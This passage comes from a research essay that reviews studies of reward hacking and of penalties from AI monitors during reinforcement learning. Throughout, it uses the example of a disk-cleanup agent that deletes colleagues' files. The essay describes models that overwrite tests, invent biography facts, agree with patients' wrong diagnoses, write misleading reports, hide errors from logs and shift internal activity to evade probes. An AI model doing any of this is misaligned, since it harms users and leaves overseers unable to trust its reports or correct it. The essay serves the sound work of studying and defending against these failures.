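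This is compatible with Wang's finding that better judges hold up better. Wang's policies mostly got ordinary but wrong solutions accepted, which is the kind of mistake an accuracy test measures. Lyu and colleagues measured accuracy on the policy's own answers, which contain almost no stray brackets, so a judge could score well and still have the flaw. A side-effect critic that performs well on the starting policy's runs could likewise misjudge a kind of report that those runs rarely contain.

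### Why the difficulty of the task matters

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, one hard and one easy. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems, and it never did so on the easy ones. The hard problems also came from a different mix of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why difficulty should matter. After comparing each reward with the group's average, GRPO divides the difference by the spread. In a group of eight where a share q of the responses earn the reward, each rewarded response gets an advantage, or push toward being repeated, of

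√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

If one response in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If six do, each has an advantage of about 0.5. On a hard problem, an exploit that the critic accepts is often the only response in its group that earns the reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

A pattern can even become less common during training if the judge accepts it less often than the policy's other responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that replaces a with (a − q) / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. The table shows the score, multiplied by 256 runs, for the invented server example.

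| How the agent describes the deletion | Exposure | Push per step if 20% of all runs earn the reward | Push per step if 65% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 2.56 | 3.8 | −1.6 |
| States that nobody lost anything | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Training discourages the maintenance description if most runs can free enough space harmlessly, because a harmful run with that description fails more often than the average run. But if harmless cleanups rarely free enough space, training strongly reinforces it. An audit on easy jobs could therefore miss the weakness that agents learn to exploit on hard ones.

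### Patterns that training data already contains

The main weakness of this evidence is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policy exploited first. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The policy also never exploited xVerify, a small judge model built to check answers, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of problems.

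But developers can introduce such patterns by accident. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions, in which an AI judge scored answers against a list of criteria. In one, the model imitated complete answers by a larger model that had seen the criteria and been told to maximize its score. In the other, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's predictions for each next word.

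After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2 percent of the first model's responses referred to the criteria or contained praise for their own correctness, compared with 1.7 percent of the second model's. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second model's barely changed. The researchers suggest that the larger model's answers already contained some self-praise, which reinforcement learning amplified. If so, the exploit arose without anyone planting it, and the choice of training examples determined whether it spread.

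A server agent might start with a similar habit. Developers often train agents to imitate successful runs, which tend to end with a confident summary. An agent trained this way would write reassuring reports from the start, so the exposure of that weakness could be high even if the critic believes only a small share of the reports.

### Biases that accompany good work

Exposure depends on how often the starting policy produces a pattern, but training can change that frequency before any exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a test environment called CHERRL. They started with an ordinary AI judge and added a known bias:

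J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

J_unbiased is the ordinary judge's score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The policy trains on J_biased, and the researchers can track its two parts separately. If the bonus grows while the ordinary score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the bias.

They injected four biases, which favored certain words, blessing phrases (a bias of tone), self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and on health questions. For each bias, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, by dividing the odds that a good answer contains the favored feature by the odds that a bad answer does. If 20 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones contain it, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9),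 or 2.25.

| Task | Injected bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

In both tasks, the policy exploited a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded was more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that reinforcing good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. The feature becomes more common, so more answers receive the bonus. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the ordinary part of the score tended to favor answers without it, and the policy took much longer to exploit it.

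The order stayed the same when the size of the bonus changed, but this result comes from six runs with one small model. The policy never exploited the tone bias in instruction following or the format bias in health. The paper suggests that those features were too rare for the policy to find in time, which would fit the exposure account.

Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, the model satisfied the format requirement 66 percent of the time and each of the other requirements at least 95 percent of the time. The format exploit took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other exploits spread much faster.

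Self-praise came last in both of these tasks, but it could come much earlier when the penalty is for side effects. A careful agent on the server can truthfully report that it left everybody else's files alone. Training that rewards careful runs would then make this statement more common, including in some harmful runs. If the critic penalizes those runs less because of the statement, the agent has learned an exploit from what began as honest reporting. Developers would therefore benefit from studying what harmless runs have in common, as well as known tricks.

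### Fooling the judge and satisfying an incomplete rubric

A critic that follows its instructions correctly can also give a harmful run a low penalty if the instructions omit the harm. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish this problem from errors by the judge. They trained models on medical and science questions, each with a rubric that lists weighted criteria. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the judge credits, divided by the total weight.

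Three stronger models applied the same rubric to the same answers to check the training judge for errors. The measure was the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last check that all three stronger models rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise during training.

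The judges erred by crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferring something the answer never stated, or accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix hardly changed between judges or during training. On the server, a critic checking whether the agent "backed up the files and told their owners" might pass a run in which the agent only told the owners.

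To find gaps in the rubric, the researchers used the three strong models to compare the original medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

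An agent can learn to write longer answers even if the judge does not favor length. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, and criteria about false or unwanted content made up only 8.6 percent. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric asks for and loses little for its extra mistakes. During training, the answers became much longer and included more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, and they did not test whether a different mix of criteria would prevent the changes.

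A rubric for side effects would have to check mostly for the absence of harm, such as whether no files are missing, so length alone should help an agent less. But a developer can easily write criteria for good practice by mistake, such as whether the agent explained each deletion, made a backup and notified the owners. An agent could do all of that at length and, if its backup was corrupt, still delete the only usable copy of the measurements. A more capable critic applying the same rubric would also pass this run. The developer would need to add a criterion for whether the owners can restore the files.

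Rescoring the agent's runs with a stronger critic can show which problem a developer has. If the stronger critic has the same instructions and rejects runs that the training critic passed, the training critic is making errors. If it rejects them only when it judges without those instructions whether the owners would object, the instructions have a gap. Neither test catches harm that the stronger critic also fails to recognize.

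### What an audit before training can predict

An audit based on exposure would begin with a list of suspected weaknesses. The developer would sample the starting policy to see how often each one occurs in harmful runs, then measure how often those runs escape the penalty. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples per starting policy and set of problems, equal to about 5 percent of the responses in one training run. For a side-effect penalty, the developer should measure how often the distilled model accepts harmful runs, as well as how often the critic does, because the agent trains against the distilled model. Lyu and colleagues could check answers automatically, but on the server the files' owners would have to judge which sampled runs did harm.

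Such an audit could show the developer which weakness the agent is likely to exploit first, but fixing only that one may not delay exploitation much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before.

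The audit also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. The same could happen on the server. Once nearly every run uses the maintenance description, the average reward is about 0.5. A false assurance that the critic passes 90 percent of the time then earns more than average, so training can reinforce it if the agent still tries it occasionally.

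A weakness that never appears in the sample may also matter in a longer run. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its exposure is very probably below 0.19. By the timing formula, a pattern with an exposure of 0.19 would take hold after roughly 1,550 steps. This is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from 300-step runs in which no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over first. But it shows why 300 steps in which no pattern takes hold are weak evidence that none will in a run ten times as long. The formula also can't give a prediction for a pattern that nobody thought to list.

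A developer can look for these later exploits in the training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses without being told which bias the researchers had injected. Its best version estimated the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of six runs. In the sixth, where the exploit spread slowly, its estimate was 82 steps late. At 256 cleanups per step, an agent training on a live server would complete about 21,000 more cleanups during that delay.

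## Whether a penalty stops the behavior or teaches the agent to avoid detection

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge's approval was the reward, so the policy gained directly from the judge's mistakes. Under a side-effect penalty, an agent can keep its task reward either by avoiding harm or by causing harm the critic doesn't flag.

The most thorough test of whether a penalty stops the behavior or teaches the agent to avoid detection is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda. The penalty in that study was for cheating on a task, not for side effects.

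### Penalizing a model that cheats on its tests

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on 256 responses per step. They ran each setting ten times, each time with the data in a different order. In the main task, the model wrote programs for 992 medium and hard coding problems, about 20 percent of which it could solve at the start. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3.0 if it passed the tests. The task had a flaw that let a program replace the official tests with its own. Without a penalty, the model learned to exploit this flaw in all ten runs, although nobody prompted it to or showed it examples.

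The researchers tried two kinds of monitor to catch the cheating. One was a judge, a much larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which scored each response from 0 to 10. Its instructions described cheating in general and did not mention the flaw, so its task was roughly that of a side-effect critic that has to detect harms nobody listed. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model processes a response. The researchers trained it on examples of deception unrelated to coding. A flagged response lost 3.0 in reward, as much as passing the tests earned.

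On stored examples, the judge flagged 67 percent of cheating responses and 3.5 percent of the others. The probe flagged 51 percent of cheating responses and about 10 percent of the others. In most runs, penalties based on these detectors did not stop the cheating. After training against the judge, the model solved only slightly more problems than before training, and far fewer than a model trained without the flaw. After training against the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

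### Why random errors do less damage

To test how much the monitors' accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels, so that the monitors were right 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time. The 90 and 70 percent versions prevented cheating and improved the model's coding at least as well as the real judge and probe. Some of the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

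The paper explains the effect of the 90 percent monitor with expected rewards. Cheating earns 3.5 when the monitor misses it and 0.5 when the monitor catches it, which averages to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

By the time cheating usually took off, the model solved about 35 percent of problems honestly. If the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

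Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more reward on average than cheating, even though the monitor can flag honest attempts and miss cheating. Repeating the calculation with other rates shows that the comparison depends on how often the model can succeed honestly.

| Honest attempts that succeed | Average reward for an honest attempt | Average reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
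| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 49% | 1.67 | 0.80 |

At the model's starting success rate of 20 percent, honest work and cheating earn the same reward, but on a problem the model can't solve at all, cheating earns more. This helps explain why easier problems reduced cheating. When the researchers used a set on which the model started at 49 percent, it cheated in 60 percent of unpenalized runs instead of all of them, and it started cheating about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easy set made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not simply postponed the cheating.

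For a monitor that is right with probability a, a penalty of size w and an honest success rate s, the honest attempt earns more when

w · (2a − 1) > 3 · (1 − s)

If the monitor does better than chance, some value of w satisfies this condition. When a is 0.7 and s is 0.35, a penalty of 3.0 is too small but 5.0 is enough. A larger penalty can therefore make up for random errors, but not for an error that recurs whenever the model repeats a behavior, such as the mis-scored deletion on the server.

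*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction by adding known errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A checker that always rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format. But accepting wrong answers that had a recognizable feature did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

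The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that wrongly accepted answers on only one side of the correct value caused a collapse, while one that wrongly accepted answers on both sides only caused learning to level off, even though it made strictly more mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They find that training can tolerate only a limited amount of random error. One Qwen model reached 72 percent on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

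On the server, a critic that randomly missed one deletion in ten could therefore deter deletions better than one that missed only one in a hundred, if the second critic's misses were always deletions that the agent described as routine maintenance.

### Evasion that works on other judges

The real judge became much less accurate as training went on. The cheating it missed was more likely to come with explanations that presented the cheating as ordinary work, even though the judge's instructions warned against trusting them.

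Wong and colleagues then gave responses from three of these runs to three judges that had not been used in training. The training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43 percent. The other judges' accuracy fell by 34 percent (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33 percent (Kimi K2.5) and 30 percent (GLM 5.1). The intervals are wide (12 to 48 percent for GLM 5.1) because there were only three runs, but none includes zero.

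This weakens the obvious safeguard of training the agent against one critic and checking the results with another, in the expectation that an agent that had learned to mislead the first would not mislead the second. Most of the loss of accuracy here carried over to other judges. The researchers suggest that their judges or prompts may have been too weak. However, Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes, so adding language models to a panel may help less than their number suggests.

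Using a stronger judge for the penalty helped. A model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of test problems afterward, compared with 12.7 percent for one trained against the Qwen3 judge. Letting the judge reason before scoring made the Qwen3 judge more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### Evasion inside the model

A model can evade a probe in two ways. It can cheat in ways the probe already misjudged before training, or it can change its own internal activity so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To tell these apart, the researchers ran the probe on the same response twice, once with the trained model's internal activity and once with the original model's. They call the difference between the two scores representation drift.

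In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made. The drift came later, when cheating was already common, and was concentrated around the layer the probe read. The model received only an ordinary reward and no direct information about how the probe worked, so this kind of evasion doesn't require access to the monitor.

A distilled penalty is computed from a record of the run, not from the agent's internal activity, so the agent couldn't lower the penalty through drift in that activity. It could still find records that the penalty scores incorrectly, which is also how evasion of the probe began.

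The absence of cheating doesn't prove that a monitor still works. In one run, a probe set to be very sensitive flagged about 60 percent of responses at the start. The model never took up cheating, so these were false alarms, and by step 400 they had almost disappeared. But when the researchers tested the probe on stored examples of cheating, the share it caught had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. If the model had started cheating later, the probe would have missed about half of it.

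### How large the penalty should be

To compare different kinds of penalties, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the penalty by the average size of the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. They varied this ratio by changing the penalty's size, the threshold for flagging a response, and how a flag affected training.

Small or infrequent penalties did not prevent cheating. The model had no need to evade the monitor, because cheating was still worthwhile despite the occasional penalty. As the penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward, fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65). But with probes, larger relative penalties also went with more drift, though this relationship was much weaker. The correlation between the penalty's relative size and the drift score was −0.24, where more negative scores mean more evasion.

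In the strongest setting, the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40 percent of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve problems and typically wrote short programs that did nothing useful. These programs received almost no penalty, so they received more reward than failed attempts that the monitor flagged. Similarly, a heavy penalty weight made doing nothing the best option in the server example.

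Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results from large penalties in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and instructed it to pass the visible tests by any means. Their pipeline resembles the one for a distilled penalty. GPT-5.4 judged whether recorded attempts contained cheating, smaller detectors learned to predict those judgments, and training subtracted λ times a detector's score from the reward. The main detector took the model's internal activity as input. The table gives results after 120 steps for one version of this detector and one mix of training problems.

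| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

In Jiang and colleagues' test on another mix of problems, a weight of 2 also reduced cheating to 2 or 3 percent of passing solutions. They explain the difference by comparing cheating with honest failure. Passing the tests earns 1, so with a weight of 1 or less, a solution that cheats and passes never scores below zero, even at the detector's maximum score. An honest failure earns zero at best, so on a problem the model can't solve, cheating to pass scores at least as well as failing honestly.

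The standard penalty in Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiment had the same problem. A flagged cheat lost 3.0 points of reward and kept 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer earned. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since a penalty this size can reduce the reward for cheating but still leaves an agent that gets caught no worse off than one that fails honestly.

On the server, the agent faces a comparable choice between deleting colleagues' files and leaving the job unfinished. If it can't free 50 gigabytes harmlessly, giving up is the better option only if the penalty for a detected deletion exceeds the whole task reward.

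Other differences favored the detector in *HACKTRACE*. It was trained on about 133,000 labeled attempts by the same model at the same kind of problem, while the probe in the other study was trained on no examples of the cheating it was meant to detect. The model's training in *HACKTRACE* was also far shorter, with 960 attempts over 120 steps (eight per step), compared with 102,400 responses over 400 steps in the other study. Jiang and colleagues continued some runs to 360 steps, and cheating stayed close to zero at a weight of 10, but each of those runs still included fewer than 3,000 attempts.

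### A detector that read only the text

One of the detectors in *HACKTRACE*, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, resembles a distilled penalty even more closely because it read the finished files and not the model's internal activity. It worked at first as a penalty with a weight of 10. By step 240, its AUC on the model's passing attempts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated cheating as less suspicious than honest work. It scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5, and cheating had returned to 46 percent of passing attempts in training.

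The failure was specific to that detector. The one that read internal activity, which was not used in this training, flagged 96 percent of the same cheating solutions. A third detector, which combined features of the code's structure and its literal values, remained effective as a penalty for 240 steps, with a cheating share of 1.2 percent.

The model's evasion of one language-model judge also worked on another, but its evasion of a word-based classifier did not work on a detector of internal activity. A developer adding a second monitor to check the first may therefore gain more from using different evidence than from using a different model. Two critics that read the same closing report could share a weakness that a comparison of file listings would not have.

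### Graded penalties, thresholds and screening

A monitor's score can affect training in several ways. A graded penalty grows with the score, so any response with a nonzero score loses some reward. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward from responses that score above a cutoff. Screening drops flagged responses from training, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

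These methods give the model different amounts of information about the monitor. Under a graded penalty, any change that lowers the monitor's score increases the reward, even if the monitor would not have flagged the response. Under a threshold, the reward changes only when the score crosses the cutoff. Screening never lowers a response's reward, so it gives the model the least information about what the monitor flags.

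With probes, graded penalties suppressed cheating more often but led to collapse at high weights. Screening eliminated representation drift, but some runs still ended in cheating that the probe had missed from the start.

With judges, screening worked no better than penalties. The researchers also couldn't properly measure the trade-off between suppression and evasion for judges. The judge's scores clustered on a few values and it missed many cheats, so its penalties never exceeded about 15 percent of the rest of the reward. A side-effect critic is a judge, so the best evidence about penalty strength comes from the other kind of monitor, which resembles it less.

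Screening also failed for a reason unrelated to the monitor's accuracy. When the researchers screened with the true labels, so that no successful cheat entered training, cheating still rose sharply in four of ten runs. They had defined cheating as replacing the tests and passing them without solving the problem. Responses that replaced the tests but still failed, or that replaced them but also contained a correct solution, stayed in the training data, so the model could keep learning to tamper with the tests.

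*HACKTRACE* supports training a monitor to recognize attempts to cheat, including failed ones. In the task version where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Their AUC for recognizing attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, while most detectors trained on all attempts scored 0.96 or higher.

An agent freeing disk space on a server might try to delete a colleague's folder, fail because a file is locked, and then clear enough space from its own cache. The run does no harm, so if the critic judges only what was lost, the agent earns the full reward and training reinforces the attempted deletion along with the useful work. A critic that flags the attempt would avoid reinforcing it.

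### Better designs in two other tasks

Wong and colleagues used what they had learned from coding to design monitors for two other tasks. They lowered the threshold so that the monitor caught more cheating, replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. With probes, they used screening instead of a penalty.

In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. It received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Without a monitor, the model learned to agree with patients too often. The simple probe penalty did not change this, and the simple judge penalty only partly reduced it. With the improved designs, wrongful agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 points with the judge, to the level of a model trained without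 the extra reward for agreement. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the improved probe but did not fall with the improved judge.

In the other task, the model wrote a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward counted the amount of detail twice, so the model learned to invent facts. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. Correctness is the share of claims that a reference article supported.

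| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted twice, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, simple judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Same, improved judge design | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Same, improved probe design | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge design eliminated the cheating, which the researchers defined as writing very detailed but mostly false biographies. Correctness still reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward had no flaw to exploit. The improved probe reduced cheating by only about 9 points. It detected about 30 percent of the invented biographies that appeared as cheating rose rapidly, compared with 68 percent of its test examples.

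Across all their experiments, the researchers report, no method fully prevented cheating without affecting performance. They recommend fixing the flaw in the task where possible and using the monitor as a supplement. This is similar to the argument for checks that don't depend on the critic's judgment.

### An earlier benchmark with better results

The same researchers published a smaller benchmark on the coding task in December 2025, and its results were more encouraging. A penalty from a probe kept cheating at 0 percent in all three runs. A penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave some protection because the model flagged 85 to 95 percent of cheating responses, even though its judgments were right only about half the time during training. Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening did.

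The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The earlier probe was trained on examples of cheating on the same coding task. When the researchers later trained a probe on such examples again, it also prevented cheating in all ten runs. Three of those runs repeated the exact runs that had supplied the examples, and they showed no representation drift. The other seven used new data orderings and drifted about as much as runs with the ordinary probe. In those seven, the model was therefore learning to evade the probe even though it never started cheating.

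The earlier experiments also ran for 200 steps instead of 400 and used three runs per setting. A method that fails 30 percent of the time would have about a one-third chance of showing no failures in three runs.

In the earlier work, one of three runs with a monitor that was 90 percent accurate and made random errors ended in cheating. The average reward for cheating was 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, so training favored cheating wherever correct answers were rare. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty from 3.0 to 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

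### What would have to hold for side effects

These results would apply most directly if the harmful option increased reward, came up often and could be repeated. The coding model had a strong reason to cheat because it failed most problems when it didn't, and one method of cheating worked on every problem. The server agent is in a similar position if deleting other people's files is always the easiest way to free space. If a careful cleanup gets nearly as much reward, a modest penalty might work without giving the agent much reason to fool the critic.

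The developer would also need examples of the relevant harm. The most successful probes were trained on the same kind of cheating they were supposed to catch, but a side-effect critic is meant to catch harms that nobody has listed. The general-purpose judge and the deception probe are therefore the fairer comparison, and simple penalties based on them mostly failed. A developer could partly make up for this lack of examples by training the penalty on harmful runs collected from a copy of the server, at least for harms that turn up there.

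Side effects are also more varied than the cheating in these experiments. Each task had one flaw that the researchers knew about and could count. A real agent might cause twenty kinds of harm, each too rare for the developer to collect many examples. Under the exposure account, the agent would also get less practice at disguising any one of them, so variety could slow both detection and evasion. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

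Qwen3-4B worked without written reasoning, and the researchers expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training. Their judge also saw the complete program, including the code that replaced the tests. The model could make that code look innocent but could not hide it from the judge, whereas an agent that writes its own closing report can leave out a deletion.

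## Effects the critic does not observe

If the agent leaves a deletion out of its closing report and the log doesn't show it either, the critic receives the same record a harmless run would have produced, so even a critic that judges every record perfectly has to give both runs the same score.

A critic that cannot observe whether a run did harm can only estimate the probability from the run's record. If 5 in every 100 runs with the same record did harm, its best estimate for each is 5 percent. With a penalty weight of 2, each of the 100 runs loses 0.1 in reward. The total penalty is right, but each harmful run loses 1.9 less than it should, and each harmless run loses 0.1 when it should lose nothing. Because training reinforces individual runs, it will still favor the harmful ones if they free enough extra space.

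### What training rewards when the record is incomplete

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of a run. The evaluator is a person who compares the records of two runs and picks the better one. The paper does not study AI critics, but its argument also applies to them because it doesn't depend on the evaluator being human.

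An observation function O turns everything that happened in a run, s, into a record O(s). Different runs can produce the same record. When the critic reads a record, it assigns a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each run s′ that might lie behind it, and these probabilities make up its belief about what happened. Each run also has a true return G, the total reward it would earn if the reward counted everything the developer cares about. The critic can't see G(s), so it scores the record by the average return of the runs it considers possible:

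G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

In the model, the critic sometimes picks the record with the lower inferred return, but less often as the difference grows. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training on preferences recovers G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behavior. It then produces the policy that maximizes J_obs, the average G_obs. This policy may differ from the one that maximizes J, the average true return. A distilled penalty doesn't use comparisons, because a small model predicts the critic's judgment directly. That model would presumably still learn how harmful the records look instead of how harmful the runs are.

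The critic can err in either direction on a given run:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

On the server, the critic overestimates a run with a hidden deletion and underestimates a careful run that leaves an equally quiet log.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure by comparing one policy with another. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both J_obs and the average overestimation are higher, so its runs look better partly because the critic overrates them more. A policy shows overjustification if both the average underestimation and J are lower, so the critic underrates its runs less but the runs are worse. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on the details of last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they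 have no time left to plan what comes next.

Lang and colleagues adopt an existing definition of "deceptive" that covers any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require intent, and a policy can meet it without representing the critic.

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given run always produces the same record and that the learning method wrongly treats the evaluator as having seen everything. It states that a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

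A short calculation shows why. G_obs is the true return plus the overestimation minus the underestimation, so averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Training selects a policy with a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must be larger. Either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. This result holds for any belief, however reasonable, so making the critic better at reasoning would not remove it.

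### An agent that installs software

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success earns 10 more points, and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt does not appear in the log. In the version below, a hidden failure loses one point more than a visible one.

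If the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability it assigns to a hidden failure. The table gives average returns for two settings that Lang and colleagues tested.

| After installing the driver, the agent | 50% chance of success: true return | 50% suspicion: inferred return | 10% chance of success: true return | 90% suspicion: inferred return |
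|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries, with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the attempt succeeds half the time, the agent should try with normal logging. Training instead selects the policy that hides errors, because the evaluator overrates that policy's failures. This is called deceptive inflation. When the attempt succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the agent should stop. But the evaluator now rates stopping very low, because it could be a hidden failure, so training selects a visible attempt that will probably fail. This is called overjustification, because the agent does something worse to show that it hid nothing.

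Hiding errors looks better than normal logging when suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra harm from a hidden failure. If r is 1, the threshold is 0.83. However, more suspicion would never lead the agent to stop, because stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt occasionally leaves a visible success and so always looks better.

In a second task, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library. The log normally records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no installation. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the evaluator would rather not read it. If the NumPy installation has a 50 percent chance of success, the agent should attempt it with the normal log. When the evaluator thought there was a 90 percent chance that an error-free log meant NumPy was installed, the trained agent skipped the installation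 and still got most of the credit. When the evaluator put that chance at 10 percent, the agent installed NumPy and turned on detailed logging to prove it.

These outcomes come from an experiment in which Lang and colleagues fitted a reward model to a simulated evaluator's choices between every pair of possible runs, then computed the best policy for that reward model. Ordinary learning never found the truly best policy in any of the four settings. When they varied the costs and beliefs more widely, the agent's behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA task, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy task. The tasks have only a few states and involve no language model, so the experiment confirms the algebra but does not estimate how often such failures occur in practice.

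Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning method the evaluator's beliefs about each record. This led to the policy that was actually best in three of the four settings. It failed in the CUDA task with a 50 percent chance of success, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes, so a reward model can value success with suppressed errors far too highly and still fit every choice. One of the three successful settings had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

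Where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's belief provably cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. A developer would still have to know what the critic believes about events it can't observe.

### How suspicious the critic would have to be

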